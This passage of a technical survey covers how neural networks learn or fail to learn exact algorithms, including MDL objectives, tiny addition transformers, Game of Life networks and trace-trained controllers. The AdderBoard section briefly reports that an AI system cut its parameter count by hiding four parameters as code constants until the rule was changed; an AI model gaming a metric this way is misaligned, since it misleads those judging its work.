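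The result for L1 and L2 is solid, because one better point nearby is enough to show that a network is not at a minimum. The result for MDL is much weaker, because the network has 108 weights and the map covers only two directions. Almost any random step also turns round weights into long fractions, which MDL penalizes, so a hand-built network that counted wrongly would probably be the lowest point on its own map too.

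The case against weight size also depends on how precise the weights can be. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step, so they can't store extra information in long decimals. Musat proved that the smallest weight norm of such a transformer that computes a given function, measured in these steps, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows, where K is the length of the shortest program for the function. In this setting a small minimum norm corresponds to a short program, but the theorem covers only the weights with the smallest norm, not those that gradient descent finds.

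The |H| term in the MDL objective has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. They evolved a population of 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

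The search used 500 training strings to find a network for aⁿbⁿ with a single counter. The counting unit receives +2 for each a and −1 at every step, so the count rises by 1 for an a and falls by 1 for a b. The researchers proved that the network's predictions are correct to within one part in a million for every n.

The search did less well on Dyck-2, the language of well-matched strings with two kinds of brackets, which requires remembering the order of the open brackets. The best network it found scored 148,497 bits. The search missed a correct, hand-built network that scored better on the objective, at 147,804 bits.

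### Training from perfect weights

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether gradient descent stays at a perfect solution if it starts there. They used small recurrent networks for three languages and trained each network for 1,000 passes through the data with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. The table gives the test loss as a percentage above the lowest possible value.

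| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Well-matched brackets of one kind | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The test loss rose in all nine cases. Abudy and colleagues conclude that perfect solutions "are not even local minima" of the penalised objectives. They used a single seed and a penalty coefficient of 1. Under L1, the networks also fit the training data worse after training than before, so the penalty, rather than overfitting, must have moved them away from the perfect weights.

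Some of these changes are very small. A network that counted perfectly but predicted another "a" with probability 0.72 instead of 0.70 would have a test loss 0.16% above the minimum. A probability of 0.735 would put the loss 0.5% above the minimum, which is the largest figure for aⁿbⁿ, so all three networks trained on that language could still be counting perfectly.

The test could not have shown whether the counter fails on long strings, because it weights each string by its probability. All the strings with n of 22 or more together contribute less than 0.1% of the total weight, and those with n of 73 or more contribute less than one part in a hundred billion. A counter that broke down at n = 73 would not visibly change the score. The bracket test used only strings of up to 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. So the experiment shows that gradient descent moves away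 from the perfect probabilities, but not that it destroys the algorithm.

The evidence of damage is better on harder languages, but it comes from genetic search. Abudy and colleagues started the search from perfect networks and let it change only the weights. On Dyck-2, the test loss ended 2.8% above the minimum with L1, 11.2% with L2 and 19.5% with no penalty. These networks gave some correct symbols a probability of zero, which is an error in the rule itself. With MDL, the network stayed perfect. On aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, however, the test loss ended within 0.2% of the minimum under every objective.

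MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. When the search could also change the architecture, it replaced the Dyck-2 network, which took 579 bits to describe, with a 327-bit network whose test loss was 2.0% above the minimum. On a small fragment of English, the search ended with a shorter network that assigned zero probability to a correct symbol. Under MDL, a network with some error can score better than an exact one if it saves enough bits, so an exact rule scores best only when the data contain enough evidence for it.

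Each genetic experiment used the same search method for every objective, so comparisons within an experiment are fair. But gradient descent cannot optimize this version of MDL, so the experiments don't show whether it would stay at perfect weights under that objective.

Graph networks and a logic solver that start from compiled weights also drift from a known algorithm during training. For image classification, *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting how far training may move the weights from the algorithm they start with.

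### A description length with a gradient

The 2025 study by Shaw and colleagues, whose parity results appeared in the previous section, uses a description length that gradient descent can minimize. Each weight has a bell curve of probable values instead of one exact value. Each group of weights shares a second curve, which can have several peaks and is learned along with the weights. The number of bits needed to encode a weight depends on how much its curve differs from the shared one.

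Suppose the shared curve has two equally likely narrow peaks, at −1 and +1. Fixing a weight at one of them adds 1 bit to the network's description, because it picks one of two options. A weight whose value makes no difference can keep the shared curve as its own, which adds no bits. Networks that reuse a few values therefore have short descriptions, as they do with fractions, but here the description length changes smoothly as the curves move.

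Shaw and colleagues proved that objectives of this kind can be close to ideal. As the transformer is allowed more layers and longer inputs, the lowest achievable score comes within a constant of what the shortest program would give. The proof gives no method for reaching that minimum.

On parity, training from a random start did not reach the compiled weights, although their loss was far lower. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent gave worse results, with the network fitting even the training strings poorly and scoring 49.6% on longer ones. With L1 and L2, by contrast, the hand-built LSTM had a higher loss than the trained networks, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

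To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy four bits. Describing the network and the data took 99 bits with hand-set weights and 337 bits in the best run from a random start. In the hand-set solution, the shared curve had several narrow peaks. In the trained network it had collapsed into a single peak, and with such a curve it takes many bits to fix weights at a few repeated values. Both networks copied every input correctly, so the failure on this task affected only the length of the description.

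Gradient descent from a random start can lead to exact algorithms when the training data show more of the procedure. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks on records of what an algorithm reads, writes and does next. They then extracted controllers that provably add and multiply numbers of any length. The networks write intermediate results on an external grid, so they don't have to hold a growing count in a memory that can leak.

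## Very small networks with hand-set and trained weights compared

A network can be large enough to implement an algorithm but too small to learn it through training. Comparing the smallest hand-set network that performs a task with the smallest one that learns it gives a rough measure of how much extra size training requires.

AdderBoard, a public contest that Papailiopoulos set up in 2026, compares hand-coded and trained transformers on addition. Entrants look for the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. The contest lists the two kinds separately and ranks each by number of parameters (weights and other adjustable values).

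AI coding agents produced the earliest trained entries. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. In late February 2026, the records were 36 parameters for hand-coded networks and 311 for trained ones. By April, the leaderboard records were 10 and 62, respectively. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed an adder with 5.

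None of these records is a proven minimum. Early entrants found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but the best trained networks now have fewer than about 80.

### How a hand-coded adder carries

The 36-parameter adder works out the whole sum as a single number and then writes its digits from left to right. Its designer explains the method in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*.

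1. The network gives each digit its place value. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so if the score falls by ln 10 (about 2.3) with each position of distance, the attention to a marker in front of the number falls tenfold with each digit.
2. It multiplies the digits by these powers of ten and combines them into a running sum. Digits of the answer that it has already written count as negative, so the running sum is always the part still to be written.
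3. It writes the largest digit whose value in the current place fits into that remainder.

For 58 + 67, the running sum is 125. At most 1 hundred fits into 125, which leaves 25. At most 2 tens fit into 25, which leaves 5. The carry from 8 + 7 needs no separate step because 125 already includes it.

The method requires the adder to hold an 11-digit number in a single value. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so the adder uses 64-bit. Its designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method, partly because the very large output scores would make training unstable.

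The 5-parameter adder uses carries. It has a gate that detects them, and they reach the next place only through the digits the network has already output.

### What the counts leave out

AdderBoard counts a value once even if the network uses it in many places, and it doesn't count fixed position encodings. Such rules matter a lot for networks this small. *TinyAdder*, the code for the 36-parameter adder, includes a version with 95 parameters, counting every nonzero weight. The count of 36 leaves out weights that only copy a value and counts repeated values once. Another version has a count of 9, partly because it generates a run of numbers with a built-in counting function.

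A second contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. Without such a rule, entrants can hide parameters in the program. After designing the 5-parameter adder, Ganesan's system soon cut the count to one by rewriting the other four parameters as constants in the code. Ganesan then changed the rule to count such constants, which brought the total back to five.

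The trained list also has loose rules, which allow any generic training method, including evolutionary search, specially ordered training data and further training on the network's mistakes. Its record therefore doesn't show what one ordinary training run from a random start would achieve.

A network could also pass the 99% threshold by checking only the next few digits for carries. One that checks three places gets only about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums wrong. Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, proposed a similar network that looks back only two places and put its accuracy at 99.5%. That figure is roughly correct for individual digits, but the network would get only about 96% of whole sums right. The leading entries on both lists must do better than these shortcuts, because they score 100% and the contest's test adds ten special cases that include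 the longest carry chains.

### Training a 57-parameter adder

MicroAdder's network has one layer and writes the answer in reverse order, which makes carries easier. It represents the ten digits as evenly spaced points on an arc, which takes only three parameters. As in position coupling, digits with the same place value share a position encoding, which is fixed here. Training still has to find weights that add each pair of digits and handle the carries.

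Zarechnev started from a 242-parameter network and removed parameters in twelve steps, often because the trained weights showed they were unnecessary. For example, one version could place the digits on an ellipse, but the ellipse's axes came out almost equal after training (a ratio of 1.005), so the next version used a circle. The final design therefore contains information from many earlier training runs.

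At first, only about one seed in ten succeeded in training the smaller versions. About 30% of the training examples contained many carries, and the program removed these examples whenever accuracy got high enough. Accuracy then fell, the program restored them, and the cycle repeated. Zarechnev raised the share of carry-heavy examples to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, and all three seeds tried then succeeded.

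The write-up describes this as an improvement from about 10% to 100% of seeds. If the success rate were still 10%, the chance of all three runs succeeding would be one in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. But three runs can't distinguish a rate of 100% from one of, say, 50%. The runs also used a 74-parameter network, and Zarechnev lists only one successful seed for the 57-parameter version. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra carries and how much from the fixed schedule.

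How much larger a network has to be for training to succeed depends so much on the design and the counting rule that no single ratio means much. Zarechnev compares a trained adder of 57 parameters with a hand-coded one of 40, which gives a ratio of 1.43. The ratio is 5.7 if the comparison is with the 10-parameter adder on the leaderboard, and 11.4 if it is with Ganesan's. Liu estimated that about ten parameters would be enough for a design based on short convolutions (weighted sums of neighbouring positions), but used 181 in practice.

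### The Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life allows a cleaner comparison, because the hand-set and trained networks have the same design. The game uses a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A cell with three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two keeps its state, and all remaining cells are dead.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, built an exact network for one step with 25 weights. Let n be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. The network computes

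u = max(0, n + 0.1c − 3)

v = max(0, n + c − 2)

result = max(0, v − 10u).

The unit v becomes positive when there are enough live cells, and u cancels it when there are too many.

| Cell now | Live neighbours | u | v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

A last layer turns the result into a probability. To predict several steps, one can stack copies of this network.

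Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of each size from random weights, showing each a million random boards. They counted a run as successful only if the network learned the rule perfectly. At the minimal size, three of the 64 networks (about 4.7%) learned to predict one step, and none learned to predict two or more.

More than half of the networks succeeded at one step when their layers were at least three times the minimum width, and at two steps when they were at least four times the minimum width. For three to five steps, the networks did not succeed reliably even at 24 times the minimum width.

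### Why extra width helps

Springer and Kenyon explain these results with the lottery ticket hypothesis. A wide network contains many small subnetworks, each with its own random starting weights. According to the hypothesis, training succeeds when at least one of them starts close to a solution, and a wider network is more likely to contain one that does.

This could account for the effect of width. If three separate minimal networks each have a 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13%. But a network of three times the minimal width has six units in place of u and v, and three in place of the unit that combines them, so it contains 45 minimal subnetworks (15 pairs times three). If these were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 88%. They overlap, so the true figure should be lower, which is compatible with the observed success rate of more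 than half.

Minimal networks were also sensitive to their starting weights, as the hypothesis predicts. When Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to success and flipped the sign of one at random, training failed about 20% of the time. With four to six flips, it failed more than half the time. But they did not train a lucky subnetwork from a wide network on its own, which would have tested the hypothesis more directly. Width may also help in other ways, such as by giving training more routes around a poor solution.

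When every training board had 35% of its cells alive, the success rate for minimal-size networks rose to 14%. Springer and Kenyon suggest that such boards contain more cells with exactly two or three live neighbours.

Other training methods run into similar difficulty. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports no success with minimal networks on three or more steps, and similar behaviour with genetic algorithms and other search methods. The type of unit may matter more. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) recommends polynomial units, and points out that the rule is awkward because the output has to rise and then fall as the number of live neighbours grows. The units that Springer and Kenyon used can only do this in combination. A unit that squares its input could do it alone, since a cell is alive at the next step exactly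 when (n + c/2 − 3)² is at most 1/4.

Networks that are too narrow can also fail in different ways. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes how a standard network, as it gets narrower, first generalises after a longer delay, then only memorises the training examples, and finally can't fit even those.

### An arithmetic unit that training never found

Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Logic*, studied sums such as 12 + 3 − 5, giving the network each number as a plain value. They set the weights of a single transformer block by hand so that it solves the task exactly. Each number attends to the operator in front of it, and a minus sign opens a gate that copies the number into a spare slot. The output is the total of all the numbers minus twice the total in the spare slots. In the example, that is 20 − 2 × 5 = 10.

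Lopes and colleagues then trained networks of this size in 12 ways, with 50 seeds each. Most of the networks trained on numbers up to 100, and the researchers also tested them on numbers from 2,000 to 5,000. None of the 600 runs found the exact solution, and the researchers describe three kinds of failure.

In the Linear Trap, the network bases its answer on the size of the numbers and never learns a proper switch for the sign. With ordinary training, the median error was 15.5 on small numbers and 5,977 on large ones.

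The Gradient Wall arises because a gate that is almost fully open or shut barely responds to small changes, so almost no training signal passes through it. The gates in the hand-set solution receive inputs of about +50 or −50, where the slope of the sigmoid is around 2 × 10⁻²². With these gates fixed and only the attention trained, the median error was 58.7 even on small numbers.

Starting with the gates 73% open to avoid this problem led to the Open Gate Trap, in which the gates stayed open. The median error was 12.7 on small numbers and 8,471 on large ones.

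The name "Linear Trap" is somewhat misleading. If plus and minus are equally common, a network that ignores them will be off by about 50 even when it adds or subtracts two small numbers. A median error of 15.5 means many of these networks did use the operators, but in a way that broke down on large numbers. Networks given perfect attention showed the same pattern, with a median error of 6.2 on small numbers and 11,817 on large ones.

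A curriculum that began with small numbers and gradually added larger ones produced the largest median error on the training task, 600.3. Lopes and colleagues think the networks settled on a linear rule during the easy phase and could not unlearn it. MicroAdder's training also started with small numbers, but from the beginning it included many problems that a shortcut ignoring carries would get wrong.

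Lopes and colleagues conclude that the failure is a "structural inevitability" in transformers that mix numbers and operators in the same space. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because every network had the same six-dimensional design and trained for only 2,000 steps. Wider networks might succeed, as they regularly do on the Game of Life. Minimal networks succeed on that task only 4.7% of the time, so a set of 50 would all fail about 9% of the time.

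A better design keeps numbers and operators apart, so that the attention and the gates depend only on the operators. Its median error on large numbers was 40.4, or roughly 1% of a typical input. It is not exact, because its gates never open or close completely. The design also builds in part of the solution by preventing the gates from responding to the size of the numbers.

### What carries over to large networks

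Large language models have far more width than a small algorithm needs, so they are less likely to fail because of unlucky initial weights. But a wide network can still learn a shortcut that fits the training data without implementing the algorithm. A one-step Game of Life network computes each cell's next state from only that cell and its eight neighbours, which together have 512 possible patterns. The training boards almost certainly contain all of them, so a network that fits the data perfectly has learned the rule. In most tasks, other rules can also fit the training data. For example, the one-layer addition networks of Zhao and colleagues never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were.

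The parameter counts are weak evidence of how large a language model must be to learn addition. The tiny networks do only addition, and their designers chose the number format, the position encoding and often the training examples to suit the task. A language model must learn addition along with everything else in its training data, usually without such help.

As with parity, the failures to learn are weak evidence about what a network can express. The results for small networks also suggest that someone who needs a small network may do better to train a larger one and then shrink it. One of the trained entries on AdderBoard has 275 parameters and was made by compressing a trained network that had 311.

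## Graph search and Turing machines learned from an algorithm's steps

Most of the networks described so far learned only from inputs and right answers. Adding traces of an algorithm's steps should rule out many shortcuts, because a shortcut usually reaches the right answer by different steps. A network learned the bit-flipping program for parity from traces of the program on short strings, though a compiler had supplied the network's attention weights.

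In one study, graph networks trained to search a graph did no better with traces of the algorithm's steps than without them, and even the accurate networks didn't follow those steps. But in another, small networks that write on an external grid learned to add 5,000-digit numbers from 25 traces of short sums.

### Three algorithms on a five-node graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Suppose one has five nodes, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5, and the search starts at node 1.

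Breadth-first search spreads out in rounds, reaching nodes 2 and 3 in the first round and nodes 4 and 5 in the second. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can. It moves to the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour and backs up only when there is none, so here it visits the nodes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths when the edges have lengths. In each round, the algorithm checks whether each node can be reached by a shorter route through one of its neighbours than the best found so far. For example, a graph might have edges 1–2, 3–4 and 3–5 of length 1, 2–3 of length 2, 4–5 of length 3 and 1–3 of length 5. Starting from node 1, the algorithm gives node 3 a distance of 5 in the first round, along the direct edge, and 3 in the second, through node 2. Nodes 4 and 5 get a distance of 6 in the second round and 4 in the third.

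The answer to each task gives every node a parent, which is the node before it on the search path or shortest path.

| Node | Parent in breadth-first search | Parent in depth-first search | Parent in Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford can update all nodes at once, each from its own neighbours, but depth-first search can't, because its result depends on the order in which it visits nodes. In one example graph, node 5 is next to both 3 and 4, and its parent is 4 only because the search reaches 4 before it backs up to 3.

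In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) trained graph attention networks on all three tasks. These networks keep a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly update it, using attention only along edges. They also compiled breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford into networks with about 500 parameters. In the compiled Bellman-Ford network, each node stores its distance, whether the search has reached it, its parent and its own number. Each node attends to the already-reached neighbour that gives the shortest route, or to itself if no neighbour has been reached.

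These compiled networks show that the algorithms are expressible, but each network works for only one graph size because the size of its table of bias values depends on the number of nodes. There is also no compiled network for depth-first search, the task on which training did worst.

### Accuracy with and without traces

The networks trained on graphs of 4 to 16 nodes from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms with traces of their steps. On graphs of these sizes, they reached about 99% accuracy on all three tasks. The table gives the mean accuracy on larger graphs.

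| Training data | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces | 94.8% | 11.8% | 86.6% |
| Longer traces | 92.9% | | |
| Simpler traces | | 11.7% | |
| No traces | 98.7% | 16.5% | 90.1% |

The two middle rows are controls for the length and complexity of the traces. Depth-first traces are longer than breadth-first ones, so Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the breadth-first traces by adding one neighbour at a time. Depth-first traces also contain more, including the times of visits and the stack of nodes to return to, so a simpler version kept only the parents and the visited nodes. Neither change made much difference, so length and complexity don't explain the gap.

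Removing the traces did not hurt performance on any task. It may not have helped either, because the averages for standard traces on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford include runs with other settings, such as added regularisation, which lowered those averages somewhat.

The benchmark's usual score is the share of nodes with the right parent, which makes a network look closer to the algorithm than it is. If a network gets 98.7% of nodes right and its errors are independent, it gets every node right in less than half of 64-node graphs.

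### Accurate networks that follow other steps

Saldyt and Kambhampati looked for the algorithms inside the trained networks by checking whether the networks could predict the trace and whether attention selected the same neighbours as in the compiled versions. Networks trained on traces predicted the early steps well and the later ones badly. Their attention only slightly resembled the compiled pattern at the start and then diverged from it. Across runs, accuracy was not strongly related to either measure.

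One possible reason is that the architecture made the intended steps awkward to carry out. The standard network uses edge lengths to determine where it attends but doesn't pass them on to the nodes, so it has no obvious place to add up distances. When Saldyt and Kambhampati changed the network to pass edge lengths to the nodes, mean accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run improved only from 92.2% to 92.7%. The final layers that read out the answer also do a surprising amount of the computation, so the network can reach the answer without following the steps in the trace.

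They also trained networks as small as the compiled ones, from 1,024 random seeds. The best run reached 99.6% accuracy on breadth-first search and 59.1% on Bellman-Ford, which rose to 88.8% with an architecture closer to the compiled one. As with the recurrent networks for counting languages, perfect weights were unstable under further training. The compiled networks' mean accuracy fell to about 81% in one set of runs and 82% in another, though the best runs stayed at 98% and 100%.

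### Are parallel algorithms easier to learn?

Saldyt and Kambhampati hypothesise that gradient descent best learns algorithms in NC. This is the class of problems that many processors can solve in parallel in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size. Breadth-first search is in NC, but depth-first search probably isn't, at least in the form the benchmark uses.

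According to *Parallel Complexity of Depth-First-Search and Maximal path in restricted graph classes* (2025), finding the depth-first order that always prefers the lowest-numbered neighbour is P-complete, so a fast parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. Finding any valid depth-first order is easier, and randomised parallel algorithms can do it quickly. The hypothesis therefore suggests that depth-first search should be easier for networks if any valid order counts. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) reports poor accuracy even on small graphs when a network has to handle several valid orders. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because producing a range of solutions is an extra difficulty.

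The test graphs may also make breadth-first search look easier than it is. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) that the benchmark's standard test graphs have 64 nodes, with an edge between any two nodes half the time. The chance that two given nodes have no neighbour in common is (3/4)⁶², or about one in 56 million, so breadth-first search almost always finishes in two rounds, while depth-first search has to visit the 64 nodes one after another. The longer breadth-first traces didn't change this, because the search still needed only two rounds to reach the answer.

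The results fit a bias towards few sequential steps, like the one the parity experiments suggested. But depth-first search also differs from breadth-first search in needing a stack that depends on the whole graph, and Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that networks may have trouble storing such information in single numbers.

Being in NC is clearly not enough for a network to learn a task. Parity and the addition of long numbers are both in NC, yet transformers trained on ordinary examples fail to extend either of them to longer inputs. (NC is also a class of problems, not of algorithms, so it can't separate two programs for parity.)

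A task also does not have to be in NC for a network to learn it from an algorithm's steps. Scores on depth-first search vary widely with the design of the network and the format of the traces. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* describes the task as difficult unless the pointers in the traces are reversed. On 64-node graphs, three earlier graph networks that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compare scored 48%, 74% and 100%. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that infinitely wide graph networks can learn depth-first search exactly, as well as two parallel algorithms, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. The proof relies on training data that encode the algorithm's instructions, and real networks are not infinitely wide.

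### Graph networks with discrete states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova changed the network so that its computation would almost have to follow the algorithm's steps. After each step, every node and edge must be in one of a small, fixed number of states. Attention selects exactly one neighbour instead of averaging over several. Edge lengths and other numbers are kept separate from these states and only help determine which neighbour attention selects.

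Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network on traces from graphs of at most 16 nodes, feeding in the correct state at each step. It then solved every test graph of up to 1,600 nodes, on depth-first search and five other tasks, with all five seeds. The two ordinary graph networks in their comparison got at most 23% of nodes right on depth-first search at that size. When they removed the discrete states from their network, it did no better than those two.

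Discrete states also make it possible to prove that a trained network is correct. A node's next state depends only on its current state and one incoming message, so there are few enough cases to check them all. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this for their trained networks and could guarantee the right answer on graphs of any size. The guarantee assumes that the network is given the number of steps, as it was in the experiments.

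Without traces, the discrete network never got a perfect validation score in any setting tested, even on breadth-first search. The best networks used their k states to number the rounds, so they went wrong on nodes more than k steps from the start. Saldyt and Kambhampati's ordinary networks learned breadth-first search well without traces, though not perfectly. Traces seem to matter most when a network has to carry out the steps exactly.

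### What answers alone can't determine

Theory gives a reason to train on an algorithm's steps as well as its answers. In 1967, Gold studied a learner that sees examples of a function's inputs and outputs one at a time and guesses a program for the function after each example. It learns the function "in the limit" if, after finitely many examples, it settles permanently on a correct program. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every computable function.

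For any given learner, the proof constructs a function that the learner predicts wrongly infinitely often. The function outputs 0 until the learner predicts that the next output will be 0. The learner must eventually predict this, because the function might be 0 from then on. The next output is then 1 instead, after which the outputs return to 0 and the process repeats. The function is computable because one can work out its values by running the learner.

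This theorem doesn't explain why networks fail on graph search or arithmetic. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, proved that the barrier disappears if the learner only has to consider functions computable within a known time bound, such as polynomial time. All the tasks in this section so far meet that condition. The learner in the proof tries programs in order of size, which would take far too long in practice.

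Papazov and Flammarion also proved that traces remove the barrier for all computable functions, even if the traces show only what a machine does, not its internal state. They compare learning from such traces to a student watching a teacher write on a blackboard. For some machines, however, no reasonably small set of traces identifies the function.

Networks trained only on answers had already done well at arithmetic. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015, repeatedly applies the same local update to a grid of numbers. Papazov and colleagues recount that, after training on about 200,000 examples of binary sums or products with up to 20 digits, it correctly solved random problems with 2,000 digits. A year later, Price and colleagues found that it failed on long carries and on numbers made of one repeated digit. Random tests had missed these failures, as they did for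 transformers trained on addition.

### A small controller on an unbounded grid

Papazov and colleagues use Papazov and Flammarion's kind of trace in practice. Their recurrent network, the controller, works on a grid of cells that extends as far as needed. At each step the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell or stops. A hand-written "expert" program produces the traces, which record every symbol read, symbol written and move, but not the expert's internal state.

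The expert for binary addition has 11 states. It takes the last digit of the second number, erases it, carries it along the row below to a marker, and adds it to the first number at the position above the marker. It then moves the marker one place left and fetches the next digit. For 10 + 11, the first number becomes 11 and then 101.

The controller's memory is a list of numbers h. When it reads the symbol x, it computes

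new h = A[x] h

scores for each symbol to write = B[x] h

scores for each move = C[x] h,

where A[x], B[x] and C[x] are tables of weights for that symbol, and h on the right is the old memory. It writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. To reproduce an expert with 11 states, h can have 11 entries, with a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere. Each A[x] then moves the 1 to the entry for the next state. The algorithm is therefore expressible with 891 parameters, the size Papazov and colleagues used.

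The controller was trained to predict the expert's next action. To pass the main test, it had to match every one of the expert's actions on ten random pairs of long numbers and on all pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit. Testing stopped at 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Training schedules that reached the test limit |
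|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 2 of 9 |

The expert takes 70 steps to add 111 and 111, so the 25 traces for binary addition contain fewer than 2,000 steps in total. Adding two numbers of 5,000 ones each takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful controllers got every step right.

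Success depended on the training schedule, meaning the number of updates and how the learning rate changed. All nine schedules for binary addition produced controllers that handled random 5,000-digit sums, but four of these controllers failed on numbers with repeated digits. More training didn't always help. In one run, the longest repeated-digit sums the controller could handle fell from 2,630 digits to 1,062 before rising to 5,000. Two standard kinds of recurrent network also reached both limits on the binary tasks, so the result doesn't depend on this particular controller.

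### Learning to run any program

Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller to imitate a universal machine, which can run any program. The grid holds the rules and input of a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer that reads and writes on a tape). The expert repeatedly looks up the rule for the machine's current state and symbol and applies it to the tape. Three movable bookmarks let the expert jump between the rules and the tape.

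A controller with 4,335 parameters learned to run Turing machine programs from 75 traces of five programs, on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five programs and five new ones on inputs of 500 symbols. The longest test took more than 15 million steps. With half as many training updates, the controller failed on two of the ten programs.

The new programs included reversing and copying a string. The grid contained the instructions for both, so the controller did not have to learn them, but the same lookup procedure still had to work on rules the controller had never encountered.

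This result also counts against the parallel-algorithm hypothesis as a general claim about gradient descent. Running a given Turing machine for a given number of steps is P-complete, like the benchmark's version of depth-first search. A network can learn a sequential algorithm if it carries out one step at a time and is trained on what each step does.

### False controllers that fit every short trace

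The 25 traces don't determine the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a false 14-state controller for binary addition, with three more states than the expert. It behaves like the expert except that it counts the digits of the first number and stops if it finds a fourth. On 1111 + 1, after reading the fourth 1, the expert moves right, while the false controller halts without finishing the sum.

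There are 14 binary strings of one to three digits, so the training range contains 14² = 196 sums. Both controllers produce identical traces on all of them. A similar controller for multiplication, which has 38 states to the expert's 32, stops at the sixth digit of the first number. Even unlimited training data within these lengths would not distinguish the right controllers from the false ones.

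If the networks were large enough to express the false controllers, an implicit bias must therefore have made training avoid them. The 891-parameter controller may have been too small. But Papazov and colleagues also trained a second version, the softmax controller, whose weights are probabilities and which had room for two or three times as many states as the expert. These networks were large enough to express the false controllers, and five of six runs reached the test limit on each task.

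They don't show where this bias comes from. A preference for the fewest states doesn't explain it well, because discrete controllers extracted from two trained addition networks had 17 and 22 states, more than the false one. A more likely reason is that counting digits brings no benefit during training, since the correct action is the same after the first, second and third digits. The main controller's starting weights also leave its memory unchanged whatever it reads, so it would have to learn to count. The starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because a standard recurrent network that started from random weights also learned addition.

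The softmax controller couldn't fit even very small training sets for decimal addition and multiplication. Its probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1, where the gradient almost vanishes, and learning stalled. This resembles the Gradient Wall in the arithmetic unit of Lopes and colleagues.

### Proving that a learned controller is right

Testing can't establish that a controller always works. Papazov and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate, for any two grid controllers, an input length up to which testing is enough. Such a method would solve the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding whether any given program ever stops.

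They instead analysed a discrete controller that they extracted from each trained network. For the main version, they ran the network on many inputs and grouped memory lists that were close together into single states. If the resulting states led to contradictory actions, they repeated the grouping with a smaller distance. For the softmax version, they continued training with a penalty that pushed every probability towards 0 or 1, then kept only the most probable transition and action in each case.

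The proofs match the extracted controller with the expert, phase by phase. The binary-addition proof for the main version has 27 phases and 50 cases. In each case, both controllers must write the same symbol, make the same move and arrive at matching phases. If they also match at the start, they match at every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified them, and a program checks the individual cases. Eight proofs cover all the arithmetic tasks and the universal machine. The extracted universal controllers correctly run every binary Turing machine on every non-empty binary input.

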